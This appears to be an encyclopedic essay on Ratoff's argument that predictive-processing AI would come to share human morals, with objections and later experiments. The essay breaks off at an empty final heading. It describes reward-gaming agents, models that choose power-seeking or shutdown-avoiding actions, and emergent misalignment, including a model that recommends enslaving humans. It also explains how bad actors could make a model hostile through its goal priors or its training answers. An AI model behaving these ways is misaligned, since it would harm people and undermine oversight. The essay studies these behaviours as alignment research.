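# William Ratoff on predictive processing and the value-alignment problem

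## Background to 2021: how predictive processing explains action

The value-alignment problem is how to ensure that AI systems have values compatible with human values. In 2021 the philosopher William Ratoff argued that the problem may be milder than many people fear if future AI has the architecture that a theory called predictive processing attributes to the human mind. According to this theory, the mind works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. Ratoff's argument relies most on the theory's odd-looking account of what it is to want something.

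Alignment is a problem because a system can be very good at pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, designers specify a numerical reward, and training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour earns the most of it. The specified reward often differs from what the designers want. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* mentions game-playing systems that moved in circles indefinitely because circling earned more reward than playing the game as intended. The same mismatch would be far more serious in a system with power over people.

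In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means the ability to attain goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a sufficiently intelligent system will not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom's example is an AI vastly more intelligent than any human whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which therefore turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

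If the thesis is true, a bad goal does not go away as a system gets smarter. Dung points out that the paperclip maximiser might be superb at moral reasoning and write excellent ethics papers, yet have no motive to act on any of it. It might also be perfectly able to reconsider its goal, but switching to another would mean fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason not to switch. Designers would then have to get the goals right themselves. The thesis leaves open how hard that is, as Dung acknowledges.

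All of this assumes a distinction between a system's knowledge and its desires. Predictive processing, at least as its best-known defenders presented it before 2021, eliminates that distinction.

### Prediction, error and precision

The theory begins with perception. A brain receives only the effects of things on the senses, and any effect could have had many causes. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, compare the brain to a teacher who finds an insulting note in blue ink. Three pupils own pens with blue ink, each of a different brand. The teacher guesses a culprit, has that pupil write out the same message, and compares the two notes. If the inks differ, the guess was wrong and the teacher tries another pupil. It is much easier to guess a cause, predict its effect and check that against the actual effect than to reason backwards from the effect to its cause.

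According to predictive processing, the brain does this continuously and in layers. Higher layers track large or slow features of the world, and lower layers track small or fast ones. Each layer sends down a prediction of the activity in the layer below, and the lowest layer predicts the sensory signal. Any difference between the predicted and received input, called the prediction error, travels back up. The layer above then adjusts its estimate and sends down a new prediction, and the cycle repeats until little error is left. Wiese and Metzinger explain that over the long run this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for combining existing beliefs with new evidence.

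An error shows that a prediction and a signal don't match, but not which one is wrong. Which one the system trusts more depends on precision, the weight it gives to each, equal to the inverse of its variance. Someone walking through a familiar house at night should trust expectation over a few dim shapes, whereas someone arriving in a foreign city should trust their eyes. On this theory, the brain constantly estimates precisions and adjusts these weights as circumstances change.

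### A worked example

The simplest case has a single layer and a single signal. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, derive a quantity for it that, in slightly plainer notation, comes to this:

F = ½·a(m − p)² + ½·b(s − m)²

Here p is the prior prediction, s is the signal, and m is the estimate that the system settles on. The weights a and b are the precisions of the prediction and the signal. The original uses variances and includes a logarithmic term, which does not affect the best estimate because it does not depend on m. F stands for free energy, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that brains minimise. When all the uncertainties follow a bell curve, free energy reduces to this weighted sum of squared errors.

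The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the prediction, and the second grows as it moves away from the signal. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, derives the same expression with the sign reversed and describes the result as two pulls on the estimate, each in proportion to the reliability of its source. They balance at

m = (a·p + b·s) / (a + b)

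which is just an average weighted by precision.

Suppose that a system predicts a body temperature of 37°C and senses 35°C. With a = 4 and b = 1, it treats the prediction as accurate to within about half a degree and the signal as accurate to within about one degree. The best estimate is (4 × 37 + 35) / 5 = 36.6, which is only 0.4 degrees from the prediction and leaves an error of 1.6 degrees between the estimate and the signal. F is coincidentally also 1.6 at this estimate, compared with 2 at 37 and 8 at 35.

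As long as the prediction stays at 37, the system can now reduce F further only by changing the signal. If it shivers or finds a coat, and the body warms to 37, the prediction, estimate and signal all match and F drops to zero. This extension of the theory, in which action also serves to make predictions come true, is called active inference.

If the precisions are swapped, so that a = 1 and b = 4, the estimate falls to (37 + 4 × 35) / 5 = 35.4. This system mostly revises its estimate to fit the sensory reading that the body is cold, which leaves only 0.4 of a degree of sensory error.

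The formula does not quite show that the first system acts and the second does not. The lowest F that either can reach by changing its estimate is 1.6, and warming the body would bring it to zero for both. The precisions determine how far the sensed cold shifts the estimate. Whether a prediction keeps driving action also depends on whether it survives learning. Bogacz gives a rule by which the prior prediction drifts towards the average of past estimates. A system that followed this rule and sensed 35 day after day would end up predicting 35, and the error would disappear without any shivering. A prediction that is to keep a body warm for a lifetime needs protection from this kind of learning. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum observe in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that one way to protect it is to make it so precise that no amount of error can revise it.

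Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent of this sort. It sits on a line near a heat source and starts at a temperature of 20. According to its internal model, its temperature naturally settles at 4, but in fact its temperature changes only when it moves. When the agent is held still and has equal confidence in its model and its senses, its estimate of its temperature settles between 4 and 20. If it has far more confidence in its senses, its estimate matches the true temperature. When the equally confident agent is free to move, it travels away from the heat until it senses 4. Its "desired temperature" is a parameter in its model of how its temperature behaves, and the program contains no separate reward for being cool.

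### Predictions in place of desires

Many philosophers of action would describe the cold body differently. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that action requires both beliefs and desires, that beliefs alone cannot motivate, and that desires do not reduce to beliefs. A mistaken belief should be changed to fit the world, whereas an unsatisfied desire calls for changing the world to fit it. On this view, a shivering body believes that its temperature is 35°C and wants it to be 37°C. These are separate states with different contents, and the belief can be accurate while the desire motivates the shivering.

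The predictive system has a single weighted expectation of 37 in place of a separate belief and desire. If the weight is low, the expectation changes to fit the evidence, as a belief should, but if the weight is high and stays high, the expectation persists until the world matches it, as a desire does. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, illustrate the difference between the usual account and the predictive one with a rat in a laboratory cage. On the usual account, the rat presses a lever because it believes that food will follow and wants food. On the predictive account, the rat predicts a future in which it is no longer hungry, and so predicts that it will press the lever, which leads it to do so. Reaching for a cup works the same way. The brain falsely predicts that the hand is already holding the cup, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is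 true.

Reducing desire to prediction has a drawback. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so, as Yon and colleagues emphasize, a prediction that is working as a desire cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. In the worked example, the estimate of 36.6 degrees is wrong about the body by 1.6 degrees, and the system could not act without that error. Critics continued to question the reduction well after 2021.

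Junker and colleagues quote a remark by the philosopher David Lewis, "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. This matters for AI because it is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, applied to minds in general. If wanting is a kind of predicting, values and beliefs may not vary so freely, because whatever changes a system's predictions can change what it wants. But this holds only for predictions that are open to change, and a prediction has to resist change to motivate anything.

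### The dark room

The best-known objection is that if a mind only ever reduces prediction error, a creature should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, because it could predict darkness and silence and be right every time. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate this puzzle as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone (2020) revived it by pointing out that people dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity, read poetry and sometimes pursue surprise for the thrill of it. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, judged the problem serious and the proposed solutions either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

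Defenders of the theory answer that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects to be in one. Schwartenbeck and colleagues, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, note that surprise is always relative to an agent's own model of the world, and that most agents would find confinement in the dark very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* acknowledges that a bat might not. Confinement is surprising because of optimistic priors, which are built-in expectations of being in a favourable state, such as having a full stomach, steady blood sugar and a body temperature of about 37°C. These priors drive action because they resist revision. As the hours pass in the dark room, the creature's stomach empties but it still expects a full one, so the error grows until it goes out to find food. Its priors have to be more favourable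 than the conditions it usually meets, since real environments are often cold and short of food.

Andy Clark, the philosopher in the 2012 conversation and a leading advocate of predictive processing, was not entirely comfortable with this answer. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, he wrote that people in a famine plainly do come to predict hunger. Perhaps some deeper part of the brain still predicts food. But Clark doubted that such expectations are really predictions. He thought they were more like the body's capacity to heal its skin, which is part of the background against which prediction happens. Both readings explain why the creature leaves the room, but not why it wants one particular thing once outside.

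Clark (2019) takes up that question in *Beyond desire?*, where he describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, some of which are positioned to cause action. To explain how, Junker and colleagues treat a desire as a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. Someone who wants coffee predicts its taste, as if already drinking it. The missing taste produces an error, which the person removes by going to make coffee. The strength of the desire depends on the prediction's relative precision. Unlike a fixed expectation about body temperature, such a prediction can concern anything, over seconds or years, and it can stop driving action when its precision drops.

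Clark applies the same approach to rollercoasters. A creature can predict that it will not remain in any one state for long, in which case staying in one produces prediction error. Clark cites experiments by Kidd and colleagues in which infants of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from a sequence of events when it was either very predictable or very unpredictable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that a system that minimises error over the long term will favour curious, exploratory actions. This fits the infants' behaviour better than it fits giving to charity, because it is hard to see what uncertainty the donor is reducing.

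An account of how predictions become precise is more promising for explaining motives like charity. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark hold that some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth. Others acquire it through repetition, as habits do, or socially, as when people adopt goals and expectations from their parents or peers. The innate predictions do not always outrank the others, and the paper gives hunger strikers as an example.

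## 2021: Ratoff's argument that predictive AI would come to share human morals

William Ratoff studied philosophy at Cambridge and Yale and cognitive neuroscience at University College London, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in cognitive science at Dartmouth College. In January 2022, four months after publishing the argument about AI, Ratoff joined Trinity College Dublin.

An AI that is hostile to people, or merely indifferent to their wellbeing, could threaten humanity's existence, so some philosophers propose that we develop only AI whose values fit ours. In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, Ratoff (2021) begins his argument by pointing out that nothing guarantees everyone will follow this policy, and that "bad actors" probably won't.

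A remedy for this has to work on AI whose makers never wanted it to be safe. Ideally, the remedy would come with general intelligence, so that no developer could leave it out. Ratoff thinks predictive processing may be such a remedy.

### The premises and the conclusion

The argument is short:

1. Any future generally intelligent AI will have a predictive processing architecture.
2. Any generally intelligent AI with that architecture will come to share our "pro-moral motivations", such as valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harmful actions, "regardless of their initial motivation set".
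3. So future generally intelligent AI will pose a minimal threat to humanity.

An architecture here is the overall organisation of a mind, as opposed to what it knows or wants. Valuing humanity as an end means caring about people for their own sake, not because they are useful. Ratoff concludes that the value-alignment problem is "significantly ameliorated" if the claim about architecture is true.

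An AI that will "come to share" human morals could start out hostile and change later. The danger would depend on how long the change takes and how much power the AI has in the meantime, so the conclusion that the threat is minimal also requires the change to come early.

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, had already made an argument with the same structure, but based on embodiment. Cruz argues that fully general intelligence requires embodiment, roughly a body through which the system deals with the world, and that embodied AI will share the foundations of human morality. These foundations are coordination, sociality and acknowledgement of shared resources. Ratoff's conclusion is stronger, because a system could coordinate and share resources with people without valuing them as ends.

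### Why AI might have this architecture

Ratoff offers several reasons for the claim about architecture, and they support claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that only predictive processing can support general intelligence. If that is true, bad actors cannot avoid using it. But the human brain is poor evidence for this claim. If the brain is a predictive processor, then predictive processing is enough for general intelligence, but other architectures might be enough too, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings like birds. Philosophers also still disagree about whether predictive processing can explain human conceptual thought.

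Predictive processing might instead be the easiest way to create general AI, since engineers would then have the brain as a working example to copy. In that case, most developers would probably use it, including most malicious ones, who also have limited time and money. There could still be exceptions, because if predictive AI does become moral, anyone who wants an AI to stay hostile has a reason to use a harder method.

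Ratoff also suggests that we may decide to build AI that is predictive. That could help careful developers, who might find it easier to choose an architecture than to specify the right values. But it brings back the original problem, since a developer who ignores a policy requiring aligned AI can just as easily ignore one requiring predictive AI.

These differences also determine how far Ratoff's argument conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If predictive processing is the only route to general intelligence, and predictive minds always end up with moral motives, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not keep its goal for long. If predictive processing is only the easiest route, such a system remains possible, though developers are unlikely to build it.

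### From predicting people to acting like them

The abstract of Ratoff's paper states that a system that predicts well would come to care about people, but doesn't explain why, so this account follows a summary by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022). Millidge thinks the argument fails overall, mainly because nobody would have much use for the kind of AI it describes, but he accepts that such a system would probably be safe.

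In Millidge's summary, a predictive system learns and acts by reducing prediction error, and it learns from human behaviour. That behaviour has arguably been mostly moral and includes no successful attempt to take over the world. A system that learns from it will therefore not try to take over the world either. It might be intelligent enough to see how, but it would be very unlikely to do it, because people so rarely do such things.

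The system would behave morally through the same mechanism that makes a cold body shiver, which is acting to reduce prediction error. It observes that people mostly treat each other decently and comes to predict that it will do the same. If it is about to do something cruel, the planned action conflicts with its prediction. It can remove the error by acting decently, provided that the prediction is firm enough not to be revised instead. It doesn't need a separate desire to be good, because the prediction plays that role.

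Some invented numbers, which are not Ratoff's, show how this could work. Suppose that an AI expects to act considerately 10% of the time and gives this expectation the weight of 10 observations, as if it had watched itself ten times and been considerate once. It then sees 1,000 human acts, of which 990 are considerate, and counts every one as evidence about itself. A standard way to update the expectation is to add up the counts:

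(1 + 990) / (10 + 1,000) = 991 / 1,010, or about 98%

An AI that began by expecting never to be considerate would also end up at about 98%, and one that began by expecting always to be considerate would end up at 99%. The most favourable reading of "regardless of their initial motivation set" is that, with enough evidence, the AI's original expectations stop making much difference.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the weight of the original expectation. If the AI holds its 10% expectation with the weight of 100,000 observations, the same 1,000 human acts raise it only to about 11%. The AI would need to see roughly 890,000 acts, 99% of them considerate, to reach 90%. If its designers have fixed the expectation permanently, no amount of evidence will change it. This is a difficulty for Ratoff's argument because only expectations that resist revision can motivate, so the hostile motives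 that matter most may also be the hardest to unlearn.

### Whose behaviour counts as evidence

The AI reaches the 98% figure only if it counts other people's acts as evidence about itself. It could instead track its own acts separately, and conclude that people are considerate 99% of the time and that it is considerate 10% of the time. Both predictions could be accurate, so there would be no error to correct.

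In an intermediate case, the AI treats each human act as worth a hundredth of an observation of itself. The 1,000 acts then count as 10, and its expectation rises to (1 + 9.9) / (10 + 10), or about 55%. So the outcome depends heavily on how similar to people the AI believes it is. A child has good reason to expect to turn out like the people around it, since it has the same kind of body and needs. An AI has less reason to expect this, though training it on human behaviour might provide some.

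The AI's own behaviour is also evidence, so the mechanism that is supposed to make AI moral can also keep a harmful pattern going. Suppose the AI acts on its 10% expectation 10,000 times before it observes anyone else. About 1,000 of those acts will be considerate, which confirms the expectation. When it then sees the 1,000 human acts and gives them full weight, its expectation rises only to about 18%. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a human version of this problem, in which someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because doing so reduces prediction error.

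Bad actors could exploit this by choosing what the AI sees. If only 10 of the 1,000 acts are considerate, the same calculation takes the AI from 10% to about 1%. A defender of Ratoff could reply that a generally intelligent system needs wide experience of the world, and that nobody could hide from it for long how most people behave. That is plausible, but this knowledge changes the AI's conduct only if it puts itself in the same category as those people.

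Even with the favourable result of 98%, an AI could act like people without being safe. If its conduct matches its expectation, nearly 19,000 of every million acts will be inconsiderate. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those acts are. Takeovers are far rarer in the human record than rudeness, which favours Ratoff. But most people have never had a chance to take over the world, so their not having done it is little evidence of what they would do if they could. A powerful AI would be better compared with people who have held great power, and their record is worse.

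Considerate behaviour can also come from self-interested motives. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may care about customers or may only want them to come back. An AI that learned to predict the shopkeeper's behaviour could learn either motive. If it learned the second, it might stop being honest when honesty no longer served its interests, and it would not value humanity as an end.

### The wider theory: deciding as predicting

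Ratoff later set out a general theory of action in which other people's behaviour is evidence about one's own. Philosophers usually distinguish practical reason, which is about what to do, from theoretical reason, which is about what to believe. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) argues that practical reason is just a kind of theoretical reason. On this view, intentions are beliefs about what one will do, desires are also beliefs of some kind, and reasons for action are a kind of evidence about one's future actions.

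Ratoff's example is someone who decides to have a burrito for lunch. On this theory, the person first predicts that they will eat a burrito. They then infer that they will walk to the food truck and buy one, because that is the most likely way for the prediction to come true. The inference continues unconsciously until it reaches predictions about muscle contractions, and these predictions cause the muscles to contract. Planning is therefore reasoning backwards from a predicted event to its likely causes.

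The initial prediction comes from experience of what people pursue for its own sake, and Ratoff gives wellbeing and autonomy as examples. Ratoff says that this experience covers what "both you and others" have done. This is the same assumption that produced the 98% figure, but here it is about human beings, who have much better grounds for it than an AI would.

On Ratoff's view, evidence that someone will do something does not always give them a reason to do it. For example, a party guest might decide to tell a risqué joke, knowing that it will offend the prudish host. The guest has excellent evidence that they will cause offence, but no reason to do so because of it. To deal with such cases, Ratoff defines an intention as a belief that one will do something intentionally because this very belief puts rational pressure on one to do it. The guest has such a belief about telling the joke, but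 not about causing offence, which they expect to happen whether or not they predict it.

The restriction makes the step to moral AI harder. An AI that has watched 1,000 human acts might foresee that it will behave considerately, as the guest foresees the offence. But the evidence gives the AI a reason to be considerate for its own sake only if it indicates that the AI will pursue other people's good as an end, partly as a result of that evidence, and a tally of outward behaviour does not obviously indicate this.

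Another of Ratoff's cases shows how much the theory depends on the record of what humans pursue. A reliable seer tells you that you will intentionally murder your father as a result of the belief you are now forming. If intentions are beliefs, trusting the seer would seem to be enough to give you a rational intention to commit murder. Ratoff answers that you could not rationally believe that you will kill your father as an end, because you know that neither you nor anyone else pursues that for its own sake. Nor could you intend it as a means, because that intention would have to follow from an end you already intended, and this belief came from the seer.

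Ratoff's answer relies on a fairly optimistic view of human ends. He takes them to be self-interest, the good of others and what morality requires, though he allows for exceptions such as knowledge and the worship of God. A mind with a different history might not have this protection against the seer. And if an AI did learn its ends from people, it would also learn self-interest, which is worrying in a system that might come to see people as a threat.

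### Reasons and forecasts

In *How should predictive processors conceive of practical reason?* (2023), Ratoff argues that predictive processing commits its supporters to this theory. If desires and intentions are really beliefs and predictions, the standards for good practical reasoning must be standards for good belief. In the paper on radical cognitivism, Ratoff acknowledges that not everyone who works on predictive processing agrees, and cites Andy Clark as an example. Ratoff (2024) goes further in a follow-up, arguing that action and theoretical reasoning have the same basic aim, to believe the truth.

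Radical cognitivism is a theory of what intentions and reasons are, while the 2021 paper predicts what AI will want. Either could be right without the other. An AI might pick up considerate habits by imitating people even if evidence about one's future actions is never a reason to act. Radical cognitivism might also be true of an AI that never becomes considerate because it has seen the wrong behaviour or does not count human behaviour as evidence about itself.

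Ratoff says that radical cognitivism supports a limited form of moral rationalism, the view that we have some reasons to be moral whatever we desire. This does not guarantee that an AI will become moral whatever its initial motives, because an agent with some reason to be moral may have stronger reasons to do something else, or may ignore the reason. If reasons for action are a kind of evidence, they also depend on the evidence an agent has. On this theory, an AI whose experience consisted mostly of cruelty pursued for its own sake might have a reason to be cruel.

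## 2022 to 2026: objections, and evidence from models trained to predict people

The main objection in Millidge's January 2022 reply to Ratoff was that nobody would bother to build an AI that only predicts people, however safe it might be. Such a system's only goal is to predict human behaviour well. It maximises the log likelihood of its data, meaning it adjusts its model to make the behaviour it has observed as probable as possible. If it acts on that model, it does what a person would probably do, and extra intelligence only makes it better at predicting people. Millidge points out that this reasoning applies to any system that imitates human data, whatever its architecture.

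But people want superintelligent AI to do things that humans cannot, so developers would give a predictive system goals. According to Millidge, the architecture allows this because it requires a system to reduce errors without specifying what the errors are between. A system that reduces errors between predicted and actual sensory input imitates its data, while one that reduces errors between the present state of the world and a state chosen by its designer works towards that state. Engineers who use predictive processing to control machines already take the second approach, writing the chosen state as a prior.

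### Writing a goal as a prior

Any goal will fit into a prior. Suppose that a designer scores each outcome with a utility, a number for how much the system should value it. The designer can convert these scores into expectations with the rule

prior probability of an outcome ∝ exp(utility)

If a harmful outcome has a utility of 0 and a beneficial one a utility of 2, their exponentials are 1 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The system then predicts the beneficial outcome and acts to make that prediction true. If the designer swaps the utilities, the system predicts the harmful outcome instead, and nothing else in it changes.

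The conversion also preserves the ranking of plans. A plan with a 90% chance of the beneficial outcome has an expected utility of 1.8, and the average logarithm of its outcomes' prior probabilities is −0.33. For a plan with a 50% chance, the figures are 1.0 and −1.13. The gap between the plans is 0.8 on either measure, so a system that seeks the outcomes it expects will choose the same plan as one that maximises utility. Millidge concludes that predictive processing is an example of the orthogonality thesis and does not threaten it.

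This most weakens Ratoff's hope for a remedy that works even on AI from bad actors. If a useful predictive system gets its goal from a prior, bad actors can write a harmful prior.

Ratoff could answer that specifying a goal is easier than making a system keep it. Millidge treats the orthogonality thesis as the mathematical distinction between an objective and the procedure for pursuing it, but Bostrom's claim is stronger, because it concerns which goals a highly intelligent system could have. Perhaps a system with long experience of people would lose a harmful prior. But this answer works only if the prior can be revised, and the theory already attributes fixed priors to the brain, such as the one for body temperature.

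A better answer draws on how few priors the brain seems to have fixed. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed a few simple expectations, about things like temperature, food and perhaps social status, because DNA holds too little information to specify something like a career. People learn the rest from their surroundings and culture. An AI built this way would likewise learn most of its aims from people. But in Kulveit's account, the learned expectations serve the fixed ones. Someone learns to expect to be wearing a sweater on a cold day because sweaters keep them warm. Similarly, an AI with a fixed expectation that its owner will become more powerful could learn human manners because they help its owner gain power.

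Millidge's own claim that pure imitation is safe also needs some qualification. A system trained to maximise likelihood learns the whole range of human behaviour and which circumstances go with which parts of it, so it does not behave like an average person. It continues a surgeon's notes as a surgeon would, and a fraudster's letter as a fraudster would. Imitation is therefore more useful than Millidge allows, since a fast, cheap imitation of the best experts would be very valuable. It is also less safe, since the wrong circumstances can bring out the worst behaviour in the data.

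### Klein's dilemma

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the more basic problem is the attempt to explain motivation with predictions alone. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, says the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) poses a dilemma about how such a system could learn new values. Junker and colleagues explain the dilemma with an example about drinking water.

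Suppose that thirsty people drink because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist revision, or they could remove the prediction error by ceasing to expect a drink. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they ought to revise it. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't be the rule for doing this, because a long period of thirst without water would also count against the prediction, and they would stop expecting to drink when they most needed to. They would need a separate exception for every situation in which an action might stop being worthwhile, and nobody plausibly has such a list. A person whose desires are separate from their predictions can adapt more easily, by keeping their beliefs about water and starting to prefer bottled drinks.

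The same dilemma affects the AI that learns to be considerate by watching people. Its expectation reached 98% only because it was weak enough at the start for the evidence to change it. If the original expectation had carried the weight of 100,000 observations, it would have been a durable motive, but it would have ended near 11%, and the AI would have learned almost nothing.

Later observations can weaken good motives in the same way. After the AI's moral education, its expectation of 98% has the weight of 1,010 observations. If it then sees 10,000 acts that are all cruel, the expectation falls to 991 / 11,010, or 9%.

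Ratoff's best reply is that resistance to revision comes in degrees. A single cruel act would lower the AI's expectation only from 98.1% to 98.0%, so the expectation could guide what the AI does today and still change over thousands of observations, much as a person's character does. This makes the dilemma less severe, but the outcome still depends on how much weight the designer gives the initial expectation, and a designer who wants a hostile AI will give it a large weight.

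### Preferences stored apart from beliefs

Klein criticizes a theory that explains action by predictions alone. Junker and colleagues argue that predictive processing now comes in two versions, and that only the one that relies on optimistic priors fits this description. In the other version, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, an agent compares plans before acting. It gives each plan a score called expected free energy, which combines how far the plan would reduce uncertainty with how close its results would come to the agent's preferred outcomes.

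The standard programs store the agent's knowledge and its preferences in separate tables. One table records what the agent can expect to observe in each state of the world, another records how its actions change that state, and a third lists the preferred outcomes. The agent updates the first two from experience, but most programs have no rule for updating the third.

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue and lives where everything is blue. It explores and correctly learns to expect blue, but still prefers red. Its belief and desire therefore differ in content and change independently, as in the Humean theory. The same reasoning applies to morals. An AI that prefers cruel outcomes and lives among kind people would learn that people are kind and use that knowledge in its plans, but it would still prefer cruelty, because observing people would not by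 itself change its preferences. Such an agent is a counterexample to Ratoff's claim that predictive AI will come to share our morals whatever its initial motives.

One model would suit Ratoff's argument better. Junker and colleagues describe simulations from 2021 in which Sajid and colleagues made the table of preferences learnable too. Their agent first explores and then comes to prefer whichever outcomes it has observed most often. An AI of this kind that mostly encountered considerate behaviour might well come to prefer it. But the outcomes an agent observes most often may not be good ones. When the simulated agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. A designer also has to choose to include this learning rule, and a bad actor could leave it out.

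Ratoff might say that an agent with a separate table of preferences is not a predictive processor. Some of the theory's developers insist that these preferences are just beliefs about what the agent will do. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this technical sense means only a probability distribution, which can function as a desire if the agent uses it to choose plans. If Ratoff excluded such agents, he would also have to maintain that general intelligence will come from a version of the theory that explains less of what intelligent agents do. That version has a weaker account of planning and choice, and struggles to explain, for example, how an agent picks between two equally attractive options.

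A commenter in an online discussion of Ratoff's abstract raised a related objection, that a predictive system might treat people as physical objects, no more worthy of care than rocks or streams, unless it had a strong built-in tendency to look for needs and values. The commenter added that even if the system did infer human values, it would need a further tendency to treat them as its own.

A good answer to the worry about rocks and streams is that predicting a conversation from physics alone is hopeless in practice, so a system that predicts people well will almost certainly model what they want. Whether it would adopt those wants is harder to settle. Ratoff's best reply is that a system can learn to predict human behaviour by producing it. If it is trained to generate what a person would do next, which is roughly how language models begin, then predicting people and acting like them are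 the same activity.

### Language models as a partial test

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further on example answers and with rewards for good ones. In Filan's interview, Kulveit describes the first stage as a strange edge case of active inference, because the model receives input but does nothing to change it. A deployed model's answers affect the world, but those effects reach its training slowly, if at all. Language models learn from fiction and argument as well as from records of what people did. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether learning to predict people produces good conduct, but not whether a full predictive mind would behave well.

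In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the training text matters. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

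The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful for gaining power, avoiding shutdown or the like. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would spread. Before any further training with examples or rewards, the models chose the harmful action this often:

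| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the 45% may reflect confusion as much as a tendency towards harm. It still counts against the claim that imitating human data is safe. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by guessing. It supports part of Ratoff's mechanism, because a model that learned to predict good behaviour then chose it without being rewarded.

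The same figures show that Ratoff's mechanism depends on the AI counting people's conduct as evidence about its own. All four models were trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave, most of it the same, but their choices differed because of the text about AI in their training. When someone tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it seems to predict what an AI would do, and human decency is only indirect evidence about that. A small amount of text about AI apparently influenced these models more than the text about people did.

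The differences partly survived further training. After identical training on example conversations and preferred answers, the model with extra good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful and harmless, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which suggests that a bad actor could not rely on filling the early training text with villainous AI.

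Experiments that train an existing model further need less computing. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure computer code also began to recommend enslaving humans. They called this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced it in four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on 5,400 answers to medical, legal or security questions, giving some copies sound answers and others subtly harmful ones. They then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the replies.

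The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and subject, while those trained on sound answers did so at most once in 240 replies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had found the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a model that they trained only by rewarding bad advice. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

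A few thousand bad answers changed the models' behavior even after training on so much human text, which suggests that the models don't simply add up examples of good and bad conduct. Both groups of researchers found a likelier explanation inside the models. Patterns of activity that correspond to characters, such as a villain or a cynical adviser, became stronger after the harmful training. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened one such pattern in a well-behaved model, 62% of its replies became misaligned. They suggest that the harmful training may attach a character the model had already learned to the role of assistant.

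A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could happen so fast. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the assistant being a helpful character and 0.1% to its being a villain, and that the helper gives bad advice 1% of the time and the villain 90%. Each piece of bad advice multiplies the odds of the villain by 90, so after two pieces the villain's probability is about 89%. Good advice shifts the odds back more slowly, which fits the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed. Real training does not follow this formula exactly, but the example shows how a model trained on overwhelming evidence that people are decent could still need very little evidence to assign a high probability to the assistant being a villain.

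Some details are more favourable to Ratoff. Even in the worst models, most replies were not misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also trained models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, and this did not reliably cause broader bad behaviour. The highest rate of misaligned replies was under 5%, in a model that had become incoherent in about a third of its replies. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material had a stronger effect, with rates of up to about 11%. So ordinary human writing may be less corrupting than it looks. But a developer who wants a hostile model can generate such question-and-answer pairs, and the model's earlier learning from people does not prevent them from working.

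### How far predictive coding networks have scaled

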